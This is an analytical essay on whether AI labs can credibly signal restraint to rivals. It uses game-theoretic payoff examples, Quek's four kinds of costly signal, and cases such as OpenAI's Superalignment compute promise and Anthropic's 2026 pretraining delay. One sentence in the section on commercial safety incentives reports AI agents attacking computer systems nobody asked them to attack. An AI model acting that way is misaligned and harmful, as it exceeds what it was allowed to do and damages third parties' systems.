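The racer signs in both cases because refusing would leave it with 2. It would refuse only if complying and cheating were both worth less than that. Suppose A is well ahead and likes its chances in an open race, so that as a racer it gets only 1 from mutual restraint but still gets 2 from mutual racing. With even odds of punishment, complying is worth 1 and cheating 0, so A refuses, and B can infer that A is a racer. With odds of one in ten, A would sign and cheat like the other racer. A refusal is therefore likely only if the penalty is serious and the racer prefers mutual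 racing to mutual restraint.

Audiences may also punish a lab that has kept its word. If one honest signatory in ten incurs the penalty by mistake, a reciprocator that signs can expect 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, so the pledge is no longer free for an honest sender. If the risk is higher than one in three, the reciprocator does better to refuse. False accusations weaken the pledge's hold on a racer too, because a lab that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Let q be the chance of punishment after a breach and f the chance after compliance. A racer that has signed complies if

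7 − 24f > 12 − 24q, which simplifies to q − f > 5/24

B therefore needs to know how well A's audiences can tell a guilty lab from an innocent one, as well as how often they punish.

False accusations can also make a signature more informative. Suppose that audiences punish half of all breaches and mistakenly punish three in ten of the labs that comply. A reciprocator that signs can expect 2.8, slightly more than it would get by refusing. A racer that signs can expect −0.2 if it complies and 0 if it cheats, so it refuses. The risk of a false accusation works like the entry fee in Martin's model.

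An actual fee would have the same effect with less injustice. If audiences punish half of all breaches and make no mistakes, a fee of 6 for signing leaves a reciprocator with 4 and a racer with at most 1, so only the reciprocator signs. This sunk cost deters the racer only because the penalty has already removed the profit from cheating, so the fee just has to exceed the 5 that the racer would gain by keeping its word.

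### Revealing intentions and changing behaviour

Revealing a lab's intentions is therefore different from changing its behaviour, and a rival may need only one of the two. B doesn't need to know A's type if it is deciding only whether to hold back while a well-enforced pledge is in force. But A's type matters a great deal if B is deciding whether to share its security methods or how to prepare for the pledge's expiry, because no penalty covers A's conduct in those cases. What B learns may also go out of date if A's intentions change.

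The sunk cost fails in the illustration partly because it is the same for both types. An act that hurts a racer more, such as admitting inspectors, could separate them even with the original payoffs. The assumption that B holds back only if it sees the signal matters less. If B would have held back half the time anyway, the signal is worth 4 to the reciprocator and 5 to the racer, so a sunk cost that is equal for both still cannot separate them.

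The failure also depends on the labs playing only one round. Suppose they play two equally important rounds, as in Kydd's theory. Suppose also that holding back while the other races is worth 0, and that each lab sees a one in four chance that the other is a reciprocator. A reciprocator then expects 6.5 over both rounds if it opens by holding back and 5.5 if it opens by racing. A racer expects 6.25 if it opens by holding back and 6.5 if it opens by racing. No sunk payment could have separated the two types, but their opening moves now do, because a racer that holds back first gives up an immediate chance to exploit its rival.

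This remedy fails when trust is very low. With these payoffs, no choice of opening stakes separates the types if each lab puts the chance that the other is a reciprocator below one in sixteen. The first lab to hold back is then almost certain to lose by it, so holding back is much like spending money, and the racer is again more willing to accept the loss. Kydd's more hopeful result holds in the Purdue version of the game because a racer in that version gains no more from exploitation than a reciprocator gains from mutual restraint.

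B may also learn A's type later, by seeing whether A keeps its pledge. If the penalty is strong enough to restrain a racer, both types comply and B still learns nothing. If the penalty is weak, a racer cheats and a reciprocator does not, so B can learn A's type, though the breach may harm B badly. Whether B learns it depends on why the penalty is weak. If audiences know about breaches and do not care, B will probably know about them too. If nobody can detect a breach, B may go on trusting a racer that has already broken its pledge.

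## Are there costly signals of other kinds?

Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. A sunk cost comes early, whatever the sender does next, while a tied-hands cost comes late, and only if the sender breaks its word. Quek treats these two properties separately, which gives two more kinds of signal. An instalment cost comes over time, whatever the sender does. A reducible cost comes up front, but the sender can recover some or all of it by doing what it signalled.

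Quek's main example is a nuclear base that the United States builds to show it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost. Guarding the weapons, paying specialists and living with the risk of an accident are instalment costs. Quek reports that special nuclear weapons storage at existing airbases cost $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining a single base costs about $260 million a year, so most of the expense comes after construction.

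A government can make a threat less costly to carry out by bearing some of the costs of war in advance. If it buys weapons now, it needn't buy them later, and if it builds bomb shelters, fewer people will die. It can also regain political support if voters who resented a tax rise for defence decide after war breaks out that the government was right. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of staff at the Guantanamo base, which reduced the harm a war would do to the United States without making victory more likely.

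### When each kind of cost keeps a promise

The same scheme works for a lab that promises restraint. Let k be the lab's payoff from keeping its word and e its payoff from exploiting its rival, both before counting the signal's cost. Let m be the size of that cost and r the part of a reducible cost that the lab recovers by showing restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | The lab keeps its word if | Cost to a lab that keeps its word |
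|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | k > e | m |
| Instalment | Later | No | k > e | m, spread over time |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | k > e − r | m − r |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | k > e − m | 0 |

Only the two costs that depend on later conduct make exploitation less attractive. A reducible cost can also work as an entry fee, because the lab may not get a full refund. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 10 to a reciprocator and 7 to a racer, exploitation was worth 12 to a racer, and mutual racing was worth 2 to either. Suppose Lab A signals by paying a deposit of 12 and gets 6 back if it shows restraint. A reciprocator that pays ends up with 10 − 6 = 4, which is better than the 2 from mutual racing. A racer that pays ends up with 7 − 6 = 1 if it complies and 12 − 12 = 0 if it cheats, so it refuses to pay and takes 2. If the whole deposit were refundable, the racer would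 pay it and comply, and Lab B would be safe from exploitation but would not learn A's type.

Reducible costs may suit promises better than threats. Quek notes that a government that backs a threat with a fully reducible cost recovers that cost only if the other side challenges it and it fights, so it bears the cost when the threat succeeds. A lab that promised restraint would recover the cost by holding back, which a reciprocator wants to do anyway.

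Instalments have the opposite weakness if the lab can stop paying. If a cost of 6 falls due in three equal parts and B holds back from the start, a reciprocator pays all three and ends up with 4, while a racer that pays once and then exploits B ends up with 10. The cost falls more heavily on the honest lab unless B watches closely enough to resume racing as soon as the payments stop. Quek distinguishes instalments that a sender can stop paying from those it cannot escape, and suggests that the first kind may need the support of tied hands. An announcement that a lab will spend money next year is therefore a weaker signal than having already spent the same amount.

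### What Quek's experiments found

In December 2017, Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of signal, using 1,707 American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of signal and a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X would recover the full cost if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

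| Kind of signal | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat significantly more believable only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, the average credibility rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though these differences could easily be chance. This fits Fearon's argument that a half-hearted signal does the sender no good. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs both raised credibility. The evidence for instalment costs is weaker than Quek's summary implies, because the high-cost threat was significantly more credible than the low-cost one (p = 0.040) but not significantly more credible than the free one (p = 0.147). Quek suggests that people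 discount future costs.

The ratings don't reliably show which kind of signal works best. Everyone in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have mattered a lot. People in the tied-hands version read that X would incur a cost of 0 if it carried out the threat, which some may have taken to mean that war would have little cost. A reducible cost of 2 raised the rating by 0.93, but that rating was still lower than the one for a costless threat in the tied-hands version.

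All four experiments also concerned threats. People may judge a refundable deposit differently when the sender is promising to hold back, and rival executives would have more at stake than people reading about Country X.

### The four kinds applied to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief is mainly for policymakers, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models. There they count Anthropic's delayed release of its Claude chatbot as an instalment cost. The last column below shows whether their general examples fit Quek's definitions for a lab that promises restraint.

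| Example | CSET's category | What it would be for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitments to test AI models | Tying hands | Tied hands if somebody would notice and punish a breach, otherwise cheap talk |
| Policy statements and votes in international bodies | Tying hands | A statement has the same limits, and labs have no vote |
| Licensing and registration rules | Sunk cost | A mixture, and usually not the lab's own signal |
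| Large testing facilities | Sunk cost | Sunk, apart from resale value, with running costs in instalments |
| Continuing verification, and tools that track the use of AI chips | Instalment cost | Instalments, plus a better chance of catching a breach |
| Research on more interpretable models | Reducible cost | Reducible for some promises only |
| Helping to develop standards | Reducible cost | Mostly staff time, which a lab may recover whether or not it holds back |
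| Alternative design principles | Reducible cost | Reducible only if the design pays off more for a lab that keeps its word |

Some of the doubtful classifications result from looser definitions. CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to deliver. That covers tied hands and, roughly, reducible costs, but not sunk costs or instalment costs, which a sender pays even if it keeps its word. The brief also describes sunk costs as "priced in from the start", which could include an expense a lab won't pay for ten years, whereas Quek counts a cost as sunk only if the sender has already paid it.

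Licensing is the clearest problem case. A government uses up political support when it passes a licensing law, but enforcement costs money every year and a later government can repeal the law. A lab that needs the licence has to pay the fees and fill in the forms whether it is a racer or a reciprocator, so doing so doesn't show a rival which it is. The licence may still restrain a racer if the regulator can withdraw it after a breach, but then it works by tying the lab's hands. A voluntary licence could reveal more if it costs enough to put off labs that plan to break the conditions. Martin found the same combination of entry fee and fine for international institutions.

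Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. Whether its cost is reducible depends on what the lab has promised. If the lab has promised to release only models whose workings it understands, the cost is reducible, because the research makes that promise cheaper to keep. If the lab has promised to slow down when its rivals do, better understanding may improve its products whether it slows down or not, and a racer would then recover the money as easily as a reciprocator.

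The chip-tracking tools are more useful than their category of signal suggests, because whether outsiders can use them to detect a secret training run matters more than what they cost the lab. CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

### Promising restraint between states

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply all four kinds of signal to the United States. They consider a future in which it builds AI that would let it dominate every other country. They doubt that this is certain or even possible, but a rival government might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it. To avoid such a war, the United States would have to show that it would leave other states alone even if it could destroy their independence.

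In Patell and Guest's model, State A is either restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and State B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If war reduces each side's payoff by 20, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, then avoiding war is worth 20 to a restrained A and 120 to an aggressive one. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A from signalling would therefore also deter a restrained one. Instalments fail for the same reason. This matches the result in the example of two labs, where the sunk cost also failed as a signal.

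Tied hands do better if the penalty for exploitation is at least 100. Both types then agree to the penalty and keep their word, as with a well-enforced pledge between labs. A reducible cost of at least 100 has the same effect if A gets all of it back for showing restraint. The types separate only if the penalty is at least 120, with these numbers, and the aggressive type would rather fight now than gain the advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up.

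Penalties of that size are hard to arrange. The United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, which would give legislators a chance to object. But, as with other assurances to adversaries, voters may not punish a breach. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, and a dominant state might no longer care. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

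Patell and Guest's type shift problem is that A's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. If B would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from war, it should attack once it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive and exploit it. Patell and Guest also apply this to tied hands, which seems too pessimistic, because a penalty large enough to stop a government that was aggressive all along should also stop one that became aggressive later. The problem is much worse for signals that only reveal A's current intentions.

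Escrow is one concrete example of a reducible cost. An independent party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then before breaking its promise. One proposal is to keep AI chips abroad indefinitely, where the United States could use them remotely but the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force.

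A country could also try to remove its own ability to exploit an advantage, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help it do so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and rivals would need to know that the country had no secret system without the restriction. Even a system that refused might help build a successor that would comply.

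They are more hopeful about ordinary uncertainty. Modest reassurance may be enough to keep a government that only half believes in American domination from starting a war. It may also be enough for a lab in a stag hunt.

### Which of these difficulties do companies share?

A lab's intentions can change at least as quickly as a state's, since a new chief executive or a worried board may be enough to change them. Outsiders would also struggle to rule out a secret model or a less restricted successor. Patell and Guest observe that spending on making AI systems follow rules is weak evidence of restraint if the developer would have spent the money anyway, and this applies fully to companies that need reliable products.

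The power shift problem is milder for a company than for a state, as long as the company's government can still fine it or close it down. But a fixed penalty could become trivial for a fast-growing lab, so a deposit would have to grow with the lab's revenue or computing power. A company could not easily take back a deposit by force, because courts could protect whoever held it. Unlike states, however, rival labs might face objections from antitrust regulators if they paid deposits to guarantee that they would all slow down.

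War has no close equivalent between companies. A lab that distrusts its rival can race, but it cannot destroy the rival's data centres. The contest also doesn't necessarily end when one lab moves ahead. In the model of two states, State A makes its last choice after gaining an overwhelming advantage, and State B never gets to respond. Labs that expect to compete over several more AI models can still build trust by taking small risks, as in Kydd's theory. If one lab could soon gain a permanent lead, its position would be much more like State A's.

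When their countries are rivals, labs can face the same signaling problems as states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese lab might therefore believe an American lab's promise and still worry that the US government would take over the American lab's models. The American lab cannot remove that worry by putting its own money at risk.

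### How to classify an act

The first step is to write down exactly what the lab has promised, because the same expense can be reducible for one promise and sunk for another. Most acts also involve several costs, which need separate answers to these questions:

1. When does the lab pay? A cost it has already paid is either sunk or reducible. A cost still to come is an instalment or a tied-hands cost.
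2. Can the lab recover what it has paid? If it can do so only by keeping its promise, that part is reducible. If it could recover some of the money anyway, by selling equipment or improving its products, that part was never a cost of the signal. The rest is sunk.
3. Does a future cost depend on whether the lab keeps its word? If the lab pays either way, it is an instalment. If it pays only after reneging, its hands are tied. If it can stop paying whenever it likes, the rival should ask what would keep it paying.
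4. Who imposes the cost? A lab may waive a penalty that it controls itself. If a government imposes the same cost on every lab, paying it reveals nothing about any one lab's intentions, although the rule may still restrain them all.

A lab might build a testing centre for $500 million and promise not to release any model that fails its tests. If the lab could sell the centre for $200 million, the sunk cost would be $300 million. The $50 million a year needed to run the centre would be an instalment cost, which the lab could stop paying by closing it. The tied-hands cost would be whatever penalty customers, staff and others would impose on the lab for releasing a model that failed. That cost may be close to zero if only the lab's managers see the test results.

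## What does money spent on safety reveal?

Money that a lab has already given to safety researchers looks like the clearest example of a sunk cost. A promise of money is a weaker signal, but a press release may call both safety funding, so a rival first has to find out how much the lab has spent.

### Grants to outside researchers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. They and philanthropic donors have backed a joint grant scheme since October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page values the scheme at more than $10 million. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects, selected from over 100 proposals.

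These sums are tiny beside the companies' income. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). By November its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 65 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which was far smaller in 2023, but Google and Microsoft were already among the largest companies in the world.

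Even a bigger fund would reveal little about the companies' intentions. All four contributed, so giving money does not distinguish one from another. The Forum also reports only a combined total for companies and philanthropists, so readers cannot tell how much each company gave.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a larger offer of up to £200 million to a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, on top of £100 million from the British government. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies offered credits and access to their models rather than cash. Credits usually cost an AI lab less than their face value. If providing £1 of service costs 30p, £200 million in credits costs £60 million. The cost is closer to the full amount if the AI lab is short of chips and has to turn away paying customers.

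Giving researchers credits can also win a company users. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Researchers who accept will learn to use a product they may later pay for.

### Computing power inside the labs

Computing power shows what a lab sacrifices for safety better than money does, because chips running safety experiments cannot train a more capable model at the same time. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety work used a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power, which also serves customers. If Anthropic doubled the 6 per cent to 12, its other research would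 lose about one-sixteenth of its computing power.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure covers monitoring, while Anthropic's covers research, and the two companies are measuring against different totals, so the figures do not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

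### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. They said managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

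A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Whether that broke the promise depends on how the 20 per cent should be calculated. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team, and gave three possible readings. The table treats the reported 1 to 2 per cent as a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

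| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year | Would 1 to 2 per cent break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of four years | 20 per cent | Yes |
| 5 per cent in each of four years | 5 per cent | Yes |
| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1 or 2 per cent | Not yet |

OpenAI later made the promise more ambiguous by saying it had committed the computing power to AI safety, not to that team in particular. Outsiders could not check whether other safety work had received the rest. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the full 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

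The team did not last long enough to test the most lenient reading. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Several of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage had worsened after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

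In Quek's terms, OpenAI had announced an instalment cost that it could stop incurring, so a rival should have given it credit only for computing power that the team had received. The departures suggest that staff imposed some penalty, but only after the team had not received the promised computing power.

### Which signals are hard to fake?

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock (2023) uses the term beneficence signalling for all the ways AI developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock places these signals on a scale from easy to hard to fake. For example, a gazelle's high leap when it sees a predator is fairly hard to fake, because only an agile animal can do it. The bright colours that warn predators a frog is poisonous are easier to fake, because harmless frogs can have them too.

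Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing, since both make the signal unattractive to a dishonest sender. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could apologise after cheating. Cooperation could evolve if apologies were either costly or hard to fake, even though some were false. But the players had to meet often enough, and some had to be willing to accept apologies before knowing whether they could trust them.

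By this standard, announcing a grant is more like the frog's colours, because any rich company can do it. Publishing a safety method that other researchers can reproduce is closer to the gazelle's leap, because it takes capable people and real work. But the leap shows the agility the gazelle needs to escape, whereas a good safety paper shows skill at safety research, which a lab can have without being willing to hold back when a rival does.

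Rosenstock also suggests looking at what companies reveal through ordinary business. OpenAI's decisions about who got scarce chips were more informative than its announcement of the team, but only insiders could see those decisions.

### Safety work can pay for itself

A safety budget is a weak signal if the lab earns the money back through better products. In the earlier example where exploitation was worth only 8 to a racer, a signal that cost between 6 and 8 separated the types. Suppose Lab A spends 7 on safety but gains 3 in extra sales. Its net cost is 4, which a racer would also pay. If Lab B saw the spending but overlooked the sales, it would wrongly conclude that A was a reciprocator.

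Labs have commercial reasons to invest in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has tried to make safety something AI companies compete on. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Even a lab intent on racing would want to pay for monitoring that prevents this, because customers will not trust agents that might do it.

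A rival can respond by counting only safety work that brings little commercial benefit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies any computing that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to err towards counting too much work as capabilities, because companies would otherwise relabel their capabilities work. A strict definition leaves a much smaller safety budget. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdowns, research that does little for capabilities takes 4 per cent of a lab's computing power, while capabilities research takes 64 per cent.

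Researchers who care about safety may join a lab because it funds their work, which gives a racer another reason to spend on safety. But they may also leave if the lab breaks its word, as some did at OpenAI. A lab that keeps its word therefore recovers more of its spending, which makes part of the cost reducible. This helps separate the types only if staff would notice a broken promise and a racer would mind losing them.

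### Rivals cannot see the budget

Even the Superalignment team did not know how OpenAI calculated its share, so a rival had little chance of finding out. Anthropic's 6 per cent is more specific, but it is the company's own estimate for a single week. A racing lab could choose a week when its share was unusually high, or use a broad definition of safety.

Outsiders can count the research that labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share of Anthropic's output fell markedly over time. That could mean the company's priorities changed, or only that its product teams began to publish more. Outsiders also can't tell from a title how much the work cost.

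Counting papers would become less useful if rivals rewarded labs for publishing more of them. Rosenstock gives the example of a British colonial policy of paying for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. Similarly, a lab could split one project into five papers. Reading the papers would be more informative than counting them, particularly if the lab gave away methods it could have kept for its own products.

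Audited budgets would address the problem more directly. Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log every job run on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results, and labs would face legal penalties for false reports.

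A dishonest lab could still rent chips elsewhere or misclassify its research. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if labs tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show a large cut in capabilities research, such as from 66 per cent of computing power to 20 per cent, but perhaps not to confirm a safety budget of only a few per cent.

No lab publishes an audit of this kind yet, but Anthropic has taken a step towards one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, monitor figures such as how the company allocates its computing power.

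### Rich labs can afford large gifts

If a rival's restraint were worth $1 billion to a racer, a $10 million gift would be worth making for any chance above 1% of securing that restraint. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A $100 million grant would be less than a thousandth of that.

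A lab can answer this objection by committing a share of its computing power, which grows with the company and is harder to spare than cash. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit 25 per cent to safety by the time their models score 205 on an index of AI capabilities. The figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. It is more than four times Anthropic's 6 per cent, even before considering that the 6 per cent covers only research. But such a commitment is only another promise until the models reach that score.

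In the earlier example, where no sunk cost could separate the two types, spending more would not help. To separate them, the sacrifice has to hurt a racer more than a cooperator, and that depends on what the lab gives up to pay for safety.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the lab takes computing power from customers for safety work, new capabilities in the model arrive on the same dates as before. The safety work can still cut the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model. But it wouldn't reassure a rival that fears falling behind, because the lab would be advancing just as fast. Taking the computing power from capabilities research instead would slow the lab down, which is a greater sacrifice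 for a lab that hopes to win the race. The rival would still have to keep watching, since the lab could move the chips back the following week.

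## What does delaying a model or a training run reveal?

A lab that delays a model gives up time, which even a rich company cannot buy back. It loses that time week by week and can cancel the rest of the delay.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. According to CSET, Anthropic waited until another company had a similarly capable product on the market, and lost possible revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to provoke. CSET was more critical of OpenAI because it thought the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed the system card, a long document about risks, that OpenAI later published with GPT-4.

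Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded her for the paper, and he tried to have her removed from the board. He thought criticism from a director could damage OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Altman was objecting to a director publishing the comparison, which doesn't show whether CSET had interpreted Anthropic's delay correctly.

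There are two reasons to doubt that reading. Anthropic was less than two years old in 2022 and had never run a consumer product, so it may have needed some of those months to get ready. The sacrifice also looks larger in hindsight, because ChatGPT's popularity surprised most of the industry and Anthropic could not have known in mid-2022 how much attention and investment it was passing up. A rival can learn about a lab's intentions only from the cost the lab expected when it decided to wait.

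The wait may not have calmed anyone, either. Some observers suspect that OpenAI staff heard how good Claude was and hurried to release ChatGPT first. That is a guess, but an unreleased model can alarm rivals who know about it.

Anthropic's later conduct has added to the doubts. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and the post argues that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Even if the 2022 delay was sincere, it could have been a poor guide to what Anthropic would do once it had more to gain.

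### How long does a delay have to be?

In the earlier example where no sunk cost could separate the types, Lab B's trust was worth 8 to a reciprocator and 10 to a racer. A delay might work better than a payment, because a racer hopes to win with its lead and so loses more from each week of waiting. Suppose a reciprocator loses 0.5 per week and a racer loses 1, and that Lab B responds only when the delay is over. A racer would accept a delay of up to 10 weeks and a reciprocator one of up to 16. Lab B could therefore conclude from a 12-week delay that Lab A is a reciprocator, but it would learn nothing from a six-week delay, which either type would accept.

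Weeks that A would have lost anyway don't count. If A needed four weeks to finish a data centre, a 12-week delay sets it back only eight, and a racer would accept that too. Rosenstock makes a similar point about the gazelle's leap, whose cost the animal has already "budgeted for". To interpret a delay, a rival has to estimate what the lab would have done otherwise, which is hard because labs rarely publish their schedules.

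### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking on its own, including two delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. It also adopted a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors.

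| | Training delay | Anthropic's waiting period | Waiting period proposed for law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Length | At least six weeks, from November to January | 14 days after the model's training ends | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
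| Could it get longer? | Yes, if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January | Yes, if Anthropic chooses | Yes, if a qualified agency decides |
| Status | A decision by Anthropic | An experiment by Anthropic | A proposal |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's paragraph on the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. The extra time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he also said that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more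 than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

When Amodei announced the delay, about four weeks of it had already passed if the training run was originally due at the start of November, and almost none if it was due at the end of the month. Anthropic could still avoid the rest of the delay by starting the run early.

### What do six weeks cost?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Time has also become more valuable. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to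 ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks then.

The loss in sales is probably modest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the company's current products stay on the market during the delay. At its annualised revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in about $9.3 billion every six weeks. If the next model would increase sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.9 billion in revenue, and less in profit. The cost would be lower if its researchers used the time to plan a better training run.

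Staff transfers may be the larger sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they would stay indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, but a much bigger share of the people who make its models more capable. Anthropic pays them the same salaries wherever they work, so it gives up progress on capabilities, which a racer would miss more than a reciprocator would. This too is an instalment, because the company can move them back.

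Other explanations for the delay would reduce what it reveals:

- **The ordinary training cycle.** A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks refining the results anyway.
- **A shortage of chips.** Chips that are not busy with pretraining can serve paying customers, so a lab with too few of them might be glad to wait.
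- **Legal and security worries.** Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. A company that had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier would face angry investors, and perhaps lawsuits, if somebody stole a model with such abilities.
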